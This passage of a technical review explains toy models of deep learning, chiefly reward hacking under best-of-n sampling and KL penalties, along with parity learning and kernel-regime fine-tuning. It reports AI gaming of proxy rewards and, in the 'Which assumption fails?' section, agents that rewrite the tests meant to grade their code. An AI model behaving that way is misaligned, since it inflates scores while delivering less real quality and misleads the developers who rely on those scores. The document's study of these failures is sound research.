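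Brown and Young explain this with a small solvable model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level by changing only the values of features related to it. In the simplest version, all features are equally easy to learn, do not affect each other and start with a value of zero. If the fixed level is 4, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A black cross is then worth 2, so training on it next adds only 1 to "cross" and 1 to "black". The agent now values the red cross at 5 and the black cross at 4, so it prefers its old goal to its new one.

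In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The researchers added agents trained with distracting objects in the maze, bringing the total to 298, and fitted one set of 57 constants to all of them. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two. The order of the stages mattered less than the simple example suggests, since a version that ignored the order did almost as well.

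These results come from one architecture, one learning algorithm and a single run for each training history. The preference for shape over colour probably reflects the type of image network. Language models are also trained in several stages, some meant to shape their values, but nobody has tested whether this model can predict what they learn.

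## Reward hacking: when optimizing a proxy can and cannot lower the true reward

In reward hacking the reward itself is wrong, whereas the agents that ran to the corner of the maze had a correct reward and still learned the wrong goal. In a simple solvable model, optimizing a wrong reward never does harm, however strong the optimization.

Suppose a language model writes n answers to a question and a developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, a method called best-of-n sampling. Suppose also that, across the model's answers, the proxy reward and the true reward are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a positive correlation ρ. Answers with a proxy reward of p then have an average true reward of ρp, so the expected true reward of the chosen answer is ρ times the expected maximum of n independent standard normal values. This product increases with n without limit.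 With ρ = 0.5, the expected true reward is about 0.77 at n = 10, 1.25 at n = 100 and 1.9 at n = 10,000.

A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 is a poor one, equivalent to the true reward plus noise with three times the true reward's variance. At n = 100, the chosen answer has an average proxy reward of 2.5, twice its average true reward, and about 8% of chosen answers are worse than the model's average answer. Increasing n still raises the average true reward.

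This result does not depend on normality. Best-of-n sampling makes high proxy scores more likely and low ones less likely, so it cannot lower the expected true reward if the average true reward never falls as the proxy score rises. If that average falls among the very highest scores, increasing n far enough will lower the expected true reward.

### The rise and fall in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a decline in models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They labeled pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimized language models against the proxies. With both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement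 learning, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

They measured how far each language model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This compares how likely the new and old models are to produce an answer, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new model's answers. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 at n = 100. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold reward followed

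d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the second formula to methods that learn directly from preference data, without a separate reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues trained small proxies on comparisons from a gold reward model and used them to choose among up to 12,600 answers per prompt. In some runs the gold reward again rose and then fell.

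The true reward can also stay flat while the proxy rises sharply. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automated judge graded explanations of defects. One revision of the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Part of the normal model fits recent data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then used each proxy to choose among n answers per prompt, with n up to 8,192. The highest gold reward at any n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as they had derived for independent,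 normally distributed gold rewards. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish between the two.

These fits use only the peak of each curve, so they cannot explain what happens after it. In the theory, an answer's proxy reward is its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy cannot lower the expected true reward, which at worst plateaus. If the true reward falls, the trained proxy must be overrating some of the answers that optimization favors.

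### Which assumption fails?

Gao and colleagues applied the normal model to their own results. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent normal noise, the gold reward has to rise with the proxy. It did not in their experiments, so at least one of the model's assumptions was false.

If the noise has heavier tails than a normal distribution, very large errors are much more common. A moderately high score then usually indicates a good answer, but an extremely high score usually indicates an enormous error. As scores rise, the average true reward therefore increases at first and later falls back towards the average of all answers. If the noise is also symmetric and independent of the true reward, and larger errors are less likely than smaller ones, the average true reward of high-scoring answers never drops below the average of all answers, so optimizing the score can't make the model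 worse than it was at the start.

The true reward can also fall when the proxy's error is not heavy-tailed. Suppose that each answer has a true reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the proxy equals the true reward except that a bug adds 10 to a random 1% of answers. This error is bounded and independent of the true reward. If we pick the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, its expected true reward is 0 at n = 1, 0.92 at n = 7, 0.50 at n = 140 and 0.99 at n = 1,000. Among 140 answers, usually at least one has the bonus. Often only one does, and it is picked whatever its true reward. Among 1,000 answers, about ten have the bonus, and the best of those nearly always has a true reward of 1.

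In practice, a proxy's errors probably do depend on what an answer is like. Gao and colleagues give the example that if longer answers are better throughout the comparisons, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then favor answers far longer than anyone wants. They think the decline they saw came mainly from this kind of failure, in which optimization moves the policy outside the proxy's training data. Best-of-n sampling produces only answers that the original model could have written, but at n = 60,000 it can select answers too rare for the comparisons to have covered well.

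That explanation is plausible, although Gao and colleagues did not test it separately from the others. Two later findings support it. Using 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose. The expected true reward first rose and then fell, so errors among the highest-scoring answers are enough to produce this pattern. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which makes heavy-tailed error a less likely cause.

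Agents that act on a computer can move further outside the original distribution. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes agents that rewrite the tests meant to grade their code. A correlation between test results and quality, measured on ordinary submissions, gives no information about submissions from an agent that changed the tests.

### What a KL penalty prevents

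Developers often subtract λ times the KL divergence from the proxy reward, to keep the new policy close to the original one. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's proxy reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.25, no answer can become more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as before. An exploit that the original model produces once in a million answers would still appear less than once in 18,000.

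The KL penalty no longer protects the true reward if the proxy reward has no upper limit and its errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the original model, even with the penalty. Making a rare answer common adds only the logarithm of its rarity to the KL divergence, while a heavy-tailed error can be far larger.

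For example, suppose a policy behaves like the original model except that it draws one answer in 1,000 from the trillionth of answers with the largest errors. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the selected errors are about 7, so the average proxy reward rises by 0.007. But if an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the selected errors are all above 10,000, and the average rises by at least 10. Drawing from an even rarer set of answers would raise it further. The true reward hardly changes because 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before. A developer who watched only the proxy reward and the KL divergence would see a large improvement from a very small change in the policy.

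Kwa and colleagues also proved that when the error is light-tailed, optimal policies achieve arbitrarily high true reward as the KL penalty loosens. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without measurably changing the gold reward, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

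When the true reward is bounded, limiting the KL divergence also limits how much the true reward can fall. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL divergence of K can change its expected value by at most √(K/2). Wahi uses the same inequality to bound how much further a proxy can come to overstate the true reward. The √(K/2) limit is a useful guarantee at K = 0.02, where it equals 0.1, but at K = 2 it equals 1, the full range of the reward, and so rules out nothing. Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment reached a K of about 10.

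### How often can the true reward change direction?

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for certain families of policies, the expected value of any bounded true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as optimization gets stronger. A developer who found a peak would therefore know that further optimization was pointless. The theorem covers families with a single setting for the strength of optimization, such as n in best-of-n sampling. A stronger setting must make answers with higher proxy scores more likely relative to those with lower scores. In technical terms, the family must have a strictly monotone likelihood ratio, and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the setting must increase with the proxy score. Best-of-n sampling satisfies both conditions.

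The true reward can therefore only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call the last pattern "reward grokking", although it is unrelated to delayed generalization during training.

The theorem is too strong as stated. The proxy with the random bonus of 10 meets its conditions, yet the true reward rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of optimization. A weaker version holds for best-of-n sampling. As n grows, the expected true reward changes direction no more often than the average true reward does along a list of answers ordered by proxy score. If the average has a single peak along that list, the expected true reward therefore changes direction at most once.

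Whether the true reward rises before it falls or falls from the start depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. Wahi compares two proxies for the same five outputs, whose average true reward is 0.31. The first gives its highest score to a bad output that the model produces 0.5% of the time. As n increases in best-of-n sampling, the true reward rises to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10. The second proxy overrates a worthless output that the model produces half the time, and the true reward falls from the start.

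Khalaf and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds the best strength of optimization, but it needs a sample of answers with known true rewards. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization will start to lower the true reward, and that, by default, more proxy reward plausibly means less of what developers want. The first claim is right for developers who have only proxy scores. Those who can measure the true reward of the top-scoring answers can often find that point for best-of-n sampling, but not for answers that only a future policy would produce. The second claim rests on how narrow the conditions for a good outcome seem to be. For best-of-n sampling, the condition is fairly broad, because the average true reward only has to keep rising with the proxy score. Researchers would have to measure how often real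 proxies meet it.

### An example with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out completely. A model can produce only three answers, labelled here by their quality.

| Answer | Original probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
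| Exploit | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The exploit has the highest proxy reward, so best-of-n sampling picks it unless it is missing from the sample, which happens with probability 0.98ⁿ. The mediocre answer wins only if all n answers are mediocre, with probability 0.49ⁿ. The expected true reward is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| n | Chance of choosing the exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
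|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

At first, selection mainly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. By n = 4 it chooses a mediocre answer only 6% of the time, so there is little left to gain, and more samples mostly increase the chance of choosing an exploit. From n = 19 on, the result is worse than with no selection.

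Across the original model's answers, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.88, much higher than in the normal model above. A straight line fitted to those answers predicts a true reward of 0.91 at n = 100, almost twice the actual value. The high correlation comes almost entirely from the two common answers. If all three answers were equally common and kept the same rewards, the correlation would be exactly zero.

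Training with a KL penalty gives a similar curve. The expected true reward is about 0.86 with λ = 0.05 but 0.55 with λ = 0.005, and Gans shows that it approaches 0.4 as λ goes to zero. Even a policy that always produces the exploit has a KL divergence of only ln 50, or about 3.9. The error here is bounded and therefore has light tails, so Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result must depend on more than light tails. In this example the error depends on the answer, and the proxy overrates the worst answer the most.

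A measured correlation does guarantee something if the policy stays close enough to the original by a stricter measure than the KL divergence. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proved that the gain in true reward is at least

ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²),

where g is the gain in proxy reward and each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the original policy. To calculate χ², one takes the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over the original policy. Because of the square, making a rare answer common increases χ² enormously.

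In Gans's example, χ² rises from 0.83 at n = 4 to about 37 at n = 100, while the KL divergence rises only from 0.5 to 3.1. The bound guarantees a gain in true reward of 0.10 at n = 4 but allows a loss of 0.28 at n = 100. The true reward changes by exactly these amounts, so the exploit is as harmful as a correlation of 0.88 allows. The policy that drew one answer in 1,000 from the largest errors has a KL divergence of about 0.02 but a χ² of about a million, so a penalty based on χ² would be much better at preventing it.

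### No proxy is safe for every policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) whether a proxy could be safe however the policy changes. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise. They proved that two rewards can be unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Aouad and colleagues describe this condition as very restrictive. Like Friedl and colleagues' result about honesty, this theorem rules out a guarantee of safety but does not show that a failure will occur.

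The proof relies on a policy's return being linear in its state-action frequencies, which measure how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later actions counting less. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward.

In Gans's example there is one state with three actions, so the possible policies form a triangle with one action at each corner. Policies with equal expected proxy reward lie on a straight line, and the lines for different values are parallel. The true reward also has a set of parallel lines. If the two sets have different directions, a proxy line and a true-reward line cross at every point inside the triangle and divide the area around it into four wedges. In one of these wedges, the proxy reward is higher than at the crossing point and the true reward is lower. If the two sets have the same direction, the rewards rank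 all policies either in the same order or in exactly opposite orders, in which case raising the proxy reward always lowers the true reward.

The wedge starts at the crossing point, so it contains policies arbitrarily close to the original. Keeping a policy near the original therefore does not make the rewards unhackable, though it can limit how much true reward is lost.

When the set of policies is finite, a proxy can be unhackable even if it does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 2. If a policy must always take the same action, there are only three policies, and no switch between them raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The pair of rewards is therefore unhackable, even though the proxy does not distinguish the first two actions. It becomes hackable once policies can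 mix actions. Always taking the second action gives a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. Taking the first action three quarters of the time and the third one quarter of the time lowers the true reward to 1.5 but raises the proxy reward to 1.25.

Best-of-n sampling with this proxy would never lower the expected true reward, because the action with the higher score is also the best one. Similarly, the two rewards in the normal model form a hackable pair, since some policy could select answers with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, but best-of-n sampling does not produce such a policy. Skalse and coauthors' theorem covers every possible policy, while the result for the normal model covers only those that best-of-n sampling produces.

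The theorem therefore does not predict what will happen to a particular trained network. A training run that saves 1,000 versions of a network yields only 1,000 policies, and the true reward could rise from each version to the next. A large network can probably represent policies in the harmful wedge around almost any policy it has learned, but training moves it towards higher proxy reward, which may raise or lower the true reward. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", meaning that a simple score can't capture everything people want. Skalse and coauthors proved that hackable pairs of policies are inevitable when the proxy and the true reward are both nontrivial and rank policies differently. This does not imply that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, and in the normal model a very imperfect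 proxy remains useful however large n becomes.

Geometry also helps explain when the true reward starts to fall. Aouad and colleagues, summarizing later work by Karwowski and coauthors, say that the two rewards diverge once optimization pushes the frequencies to a face of the set of possible policies where the rewards disagree. In Gans's triangle, selection first moves the policy away from the mediocre corner. Near the edge between the good answer and the exploit, the only way to gain much more proxy reward is to move towards the exploit.

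Testing a proxy under mild optimization is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform under stronger optimization or a different method. It is better to inspect answers selected with the intended amount of optimization. In Gans's example, someone who read 20 ordinary answers would have a 67% chance of seeing no exploits, but about 17 of 20 answers chosen at n = 100 would be exploits.

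## When an impossibility in a toy model carries over to deep networks

An impossibility result applies to a network of any size that meets all of its assumptions. Large networks rarely meet them all, so anyone relying on the result has to judge whether the network comes close enough. Five criteria help with that judgment.

### The same phenomenon, measured the same way

A theorem about a toy model carries over to deep networks only if it concerns the same quantity as the claim about deep networks. The theorem about minimax regret meets this condition because it limits how much reward an agent loses on new levels, and the experiments measured reward on those levels. The theorem that linear networks have no shortcut bias does not meet it, because it concerns sensitivity to rescaling, while the experiments measured reliance.

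A simple way to check whether the theorem and the experiment are about the same thing is to apply the experiment's measurement to the toy model. If it detects the phenomenon that the theorem supposedly rules out there, they are about different things. This happens with the linear model with two redundant features, which relies almost entirely on the amplified one.

The choice of measure can also make networks appear to agree. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks trained on different data, and even on images and text, develop similar internal representations as they improve. They add that, according to recent work, this convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity.

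### Assumptions that nearly hold

Every real network violates some assumption at least slightly, so it matters how quickly the conclusion fails as the violation grows. Superposition is a small example. A leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope s. With s = 1 it does nothing, so the autoencoder is linear, and with s = 0 it is an ordinary ReLU.

Suppose that a model has one dimension for two features, which are so rare that they are practically never active together. It stores them in opposite directions with squared lengths A and B. If the first feature has an importance of 1 and the second an importance of I, the expected loss is proportional to

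(1 − A)² + I(1 − B)² + (1 + I)s²AB.

With I = 0.7, the best value of B is zero for every slope s from 1 down to about 0.91, so the linear result still holds under a mild nonlinearity. Below 0.91, the model begins to store the second feature, but only weakly at first. With I = 1, the best solution stores both features equally as soon as s is below 1. The directions therefore change suddenly, but the benefit of storing both features grows gradually and is only about 1% of the loss at s = 0.99.

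The impossibility result for the Ising chain is much less robust. Infinitely many chains side by side, with no coupling between them, are not magnetic at any positive temperature. But if spins in neighbouring chains are coupled just 1% as strongly as neighbours in the same chain, the lattice is magnetic below kT ≈ 0.51J, by Lars Onsager's exact solution from 1944. The threshold is 2.27J when all couplings are equal. The weak coupling has such a large effect because it adds up along an infinitely long chain.

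Small effects can add up over a long training run. In ridge regression, for example, even a tiny amount of weight decay eventually makes the model generalize. An impossibility proof that tolerates small violations of its assumptions should therefore include a limit on the amount of training for which it holds.

### What training reaches

We can infer little from a proof about the optimum when a network has not reached it. The theorem about minimax regret has this limitation, because training can stop well short of that optimum. The proofs about XOR and modular addition do not, and the latter covers every function that a fixed kernel could output.

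Theorems about typical training runs have a different weakness. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to predict average behavior accurately, with less emphasis on worst-case bounds. That aim is sensible for engineering, but for safety, a prediction that the average run avoids a failure is much weaker than a proof that every run does.

### Several models with different simplifications

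In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins suggested that when every available model is unrealistic, theorists should study the problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trust a result more if all of them produce it. As Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this method robustness analysis. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that it tries to confirm claims without observations and works only in unusual circumstances. Michael Weisberg responded with a new account of the method in *Robustness Analysis* (2006).

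The models may also share an error. Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of giving a misleading result. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.8%. But if there is a 10% chance that a shared false assumption makes all of them misleading, the chance that all three mislead is at least 10%, and adding a hundred similar models would not bring it below that.

For example, none of Ising's variants of the chain produced magnetism, but they all relied on the assumption that a wall takes a fixed amount of energy.

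The finding that models with fixed features need more data holds up better. It appears in the proof about modular addition, which relies on the symmetry of the symbols, and in the analysis of quadratic functions. Simon and colleagues cite further proofs for random inputs whose labels depend on only a few directions. These settings differ in their data and proofs but all have fixed features, so their agreement is good evidence that fixed features cause the limitation. The proofs give no evidence about whether a particular network keeps its features fixed, so someone has to measure that network to find out.

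### Predicting where the phenomenon begins

A toy model is more convincing if it predicts when a phenomenon will start, because researchers can then test it near that point. The ridge regression model predicts that the delay before generalization is inversely proportional to weight decay, and the delay in a two-layer ReLU network responded similarly to weight decay. The normal model of reward hacking is less convincing because it does not predict where the falls that Gao and colleagues measured would begin.

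Learning rates provide a good example of successful prediction at a larger scale, although the example doesn't involve an impossibility. Developers would like to tune the learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues describe how theorists studied the limit of infinite width and derived a way to scale weights and learning rates so that features keep changing during training at any width. When researchers scaled transformers this way, the best learning rate was nearly the same at every width. With the usual scaling, it fell as the networks got wider, so a value tuned on a narrow network would have been too high for a wide one.

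Whether a small network is a good guide to a large one therefore depends on what researchers hold constant as they scale it up. The theory describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

### What a richer network cannot fix

A richer class of models removes some impossibilities, as adding a hidden unit does for XOR. It does not help if the training signal lacks the necessary information, as when the coin is always at the end of the level. It may also not help if the learning method cannot extract information that is in the data, and the best-known example is learning a parity.

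Each example x is a list of d values, each 1 or −1. Its parity χ_S(x) is the product of the values at a secret subset S of positions, so it is −1 when an odd number of those values are −1. A learner is given random examples with their correct parities and has to predict the parity of new examples.

With d = 100, about 110 examples almost always contain enough information to determine S, and a student could find it by solving linear equations modulo 2. A two-layer network with about 100 hidden neurons also has enough capacity, since it can compute any of these parities with suitable weights.

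Gradient descent fails because its signal is too weak. With squared error, the only part of the gradient that depends on the labels is, up to a constant, the average of χ_S(x)g(x) over the inputs, where g(x) measures how strongly the network's output on x responds to a given weight. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and the 2ᵈ parities form a complete set of perpendicular directions in the space of functions of x. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all the parities therefore add up to the average of g². If that average is 1, at most 10¹² parities can have a correlation with g of more than one millionth.

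Now suppose that the computer loses any signal smaller than a millionth. If a network has a billion weights and trains for a million steps, its gradients can respond to at most

10⁹ × 10⁶ × 10¹² = 10²⁷

subsets. But 100 inputs have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets. For more than 99.9% of them, training therefore follows the same path as it would if the labels were coin flips, and the network learns nothing about S. With each additional input, the share of subsets that training can detect halves.

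The argument doesn't depend on the number of layers or how they are connected. A deeper network has a different g, but the squares of its correlations still add up to the same total, so the obstacle is the same for a transformer as for a two-layer network.

### The conditions of the parity result

*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the conditions under which earlier work proved this kind of failure. The proofs assume that the inputs are uniformly random and that each gradient is averaged over a large batch of examples and has limited precision.

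The conclusion can fail with small batches, because the gradient from a single example can reveal that example's label exactly. Theorists have designed special networks that use this to learn parities efficiently. Ordinary networks are not built this way, but these designs show that the limit does not apply to every form of gradient descent.

The set of possible subsets S also has to be large. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three of 100 inputs, compared with about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50. Standard two-layer networks can learn parities on a small fixed number k of inputs from a number of examples that grows roughly as dᵏ⁻¹. The proof of failure covers subsets where both the number of inputs included and the number left out grow with d.

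The counting argument does not cover the full parity, which uses all the inputs, because there is only one such function. Abbe and colleagues show that whether a network learns it depends on the initial weights. If each first-layer weight is initialized randomly to 1 or −1, a two-layer ReLU network of moderate size can learn the full parity perfectly. In one version, a single step of gradient descent on the output layer is enough. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, gradient descent with noisy gradients does no better than guessing in any reasonable number of steps. These results use a loss that rewards correlation between the output and the label.

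The weights of 1 and −1 work because they give each hidden neuron, before training, the information that the output layer needs. If a neuron's weights disagree in sign with m of the 100 inputs, its weighted sum is 100 − 2m, which is a multiple of 4 exactly when m is even. Whether m is even determines the full parity, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. Normally distributed weights blur this information. Abbe and colleagues proved that the network can still learn the full parity after random changes to the weights of about 1/d or less. Their results indicate that learning fails when the changes are larger than some constant, and what happens in between is still unknown.

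*An Initial Alignment between Neural Network and Target is Needed* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general result. Noisy gradient descent cannot efficiently learn a target that takes only two values if no neuron is noticeably correlated with it at the start. The network's design therefore has to include some knowledge of the target. The 2025 paper explains that this result does not apply to parities on almost all the inputs, so it instead compares the initial gradients for the true labels with those for random labels.

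A system containing a neural network could still solve a parity problem without learning the solution by gradient descent. A language model that can write and run a program for solving linear equations could find S from 110 examples without any gradient steps. An engineer could also set the weights by hand. A safety claim based on the theorem would therefore have to be limited to what a network learns from labelled examples by gradient descent.

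### Fine-tuning near the kernel regime

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Theorems about linearized networks are most likely to apply to large models during fine-tuning, because a pretrained model may need only small changes. If the model's features stay fixed, one could try to argue that fine-tuning cannot teach it an ability that requires new features.

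In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method. They used RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They counted fine-tuning as kernel behavior only if the linearized model achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, the kernel changed little, and a kernel method reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

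Eight of the 14 tasks met these criteria consistently. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and some are generous. A linearized model that misses almost half of the improvement can still meet them, even though it does not describe fine-tuning very precisely.

The prompt strongly affected how closely the kernel method matched fine-tuning. For a film review, the researchers could add "It was" and let the model choose between "great" and "terrible", which resembles its original training. On this kind of task, with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 89.0% accuracy and the kernel method 88.3%. On classifying questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon, fine-tuning reached 80.3% and the kernel method 56.0%. Malladi and colleagues had predicted such a difference, having proved that a very wide model shows kernel behavior if a suitable prompt makes the task a natural case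 of what the model has already learned, so that it needs to change very little.

A kernel method and fine-tuning can reach similar accuracy even when they train differently. On a task about news topics, the kernel method did well, but fine-tuning with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, did not show kernel behavior. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large for the linear approximation to hold. A developer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy could therefore move a model out of the kernel regime without noticing.

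Developers can try to keep a model in the regime by penalizing its distance from the pretrained weights. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) proved an upper bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearization under such a penalty, but the bound grows with training time. They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base, again using film reviews, and trained with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to a frozen model.

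| Strength of penalty | Distance from pretrained weights | KL divergence from linearized model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings the two models closer with little loss of accuracy. Strong penalties do bring them closer, but by much less than the change in distance suggests. A penalty of 0.5 cut the distance by 72% without reducing the divergence, and a penalty of 10 cut the distance by 87% but the divergence by only 20%. Small changes in the weights are therefore poor evidence that a model is behaving linearly.

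Evidence also comes from larger models. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA and compared each model's kernel during training with its initial kernel. The kernel's size changed, but its direction hardly did (cosine similarity above 0.99). Adding training examples selected with the initial kernel improved the models considerably more than fine-tuning on the specialized data alone.

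They also proved that if the cosine similarity stays at or above 1 − ε, training follows the initial kernel with an error of at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε), relative to the overall size of the kernel and the loss gradient. For a similarity of 0.99, the error is at most 14%.

An error of this size may be acceptable when choosing training data, but it is too large to support a negative result. Suppose that the initial kernel has a strength of 1 in one direction and 0 in another, so the model cannot learn anything along the second. If the second strength rises to 0.14 during training, the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is still 0.99, but the model can now learn along the second direction, about seven times more slowly than along the first. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the directions in which the kernel is already strong, so it can stay high even when the model becomes able to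 learn something the negative result ruled out. To rule out a new ability, researchers would have to measure the kernel in the directions that the ability requires.

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) assume only that training on one example keeps roughly the same relative influence on other examples, which is weaker than assuming that the kernel stays fixed. They tested this indirectly in language models and found that the relative influence was fairly stable.

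They also proved a result about logistic regression that bears on how developers align language models. If training pushes down the probability of one label, the most likely of the other labels always gains probability. The remaining labels often lose some, especially if the penalized label was already unlikely. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and one gradient step of size 1 pushes down the third. The probabilities become about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second label loses more than half its probability, although training did not penalize it.

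Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain a problem with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. If this training continues for too long on responses the model did not write itself, even the preferred responses can become less likely. The toy result is relevant because language models, like logistic regression, have a softmax output layer, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The result does not prove that the same thing happens in a full model, where training also pushes up the probability of preferred responses and each word depends on the earlier ones, but Ren and Sutherland's experiments on language models agreed with it.

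### Do explanations of curious phenomena matter?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that much of the research on grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis helps in practice. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as a network gets larger. The lottery ticket hypothesis states that a large untrained network contains a small part that could be trained alone to the same accuracy. Jeffares and van der Schaar counted 389 main-track papers at three major conferences in 2024 that mentioned at least one of these phenomena.

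They argue that these phenomena rarely matter in real applications. Double descent, for example, generally does not appear in studies of how language models scale, perhaps because developers regularize their models well. If a phenomenon causes no practical problem, explaining it in isolation may be no more useful than solving a puzzle.

A measure can track a network's test performance without explaining it. One paper gives the example of counting how many of a network's weights are prime numbers after rounding. In its experiments, this count tracked test performance through both double descent and grokking, but that doesn't show that prime numbers cause either one.

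Jeffares and van der Schaar think these unusual phenomena are still worth studying because they help test broad theories of deep learning, and they credit grokking with prompting better measures of progress during training. They object to explanations that fit one curious case and predict nothing else. Such an explanation would also fail the criterion about predicting where a phenomenon begins.

Simon and colleagues answer a similar doubt about deep learning theory in general. They argue that a theory of one small part of a system can be useful long before anyone understands the whole, as with the method for choosing learning rates.

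Safety provides a stronger reason to study phenomena that don't appear in practice, because developers may change the methods that prevent them. For example, regularization suppresses double descent, so double descent could return without it. Explaining a phenomenon can therefore show how long its absence is likely to last. This matters more for a dangerous failure than for an unusual learning curve, since waiting for the failure to appear in a deployed system could cause serious harm.

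This reply justifies studying rare phenomena, but not every explanation of them is useful. Developers would still learn little about language models from an account of grokking that applied only to one arithmetic task. The objection also doesn't apply to reward hacking, which already occurs in practical systems.

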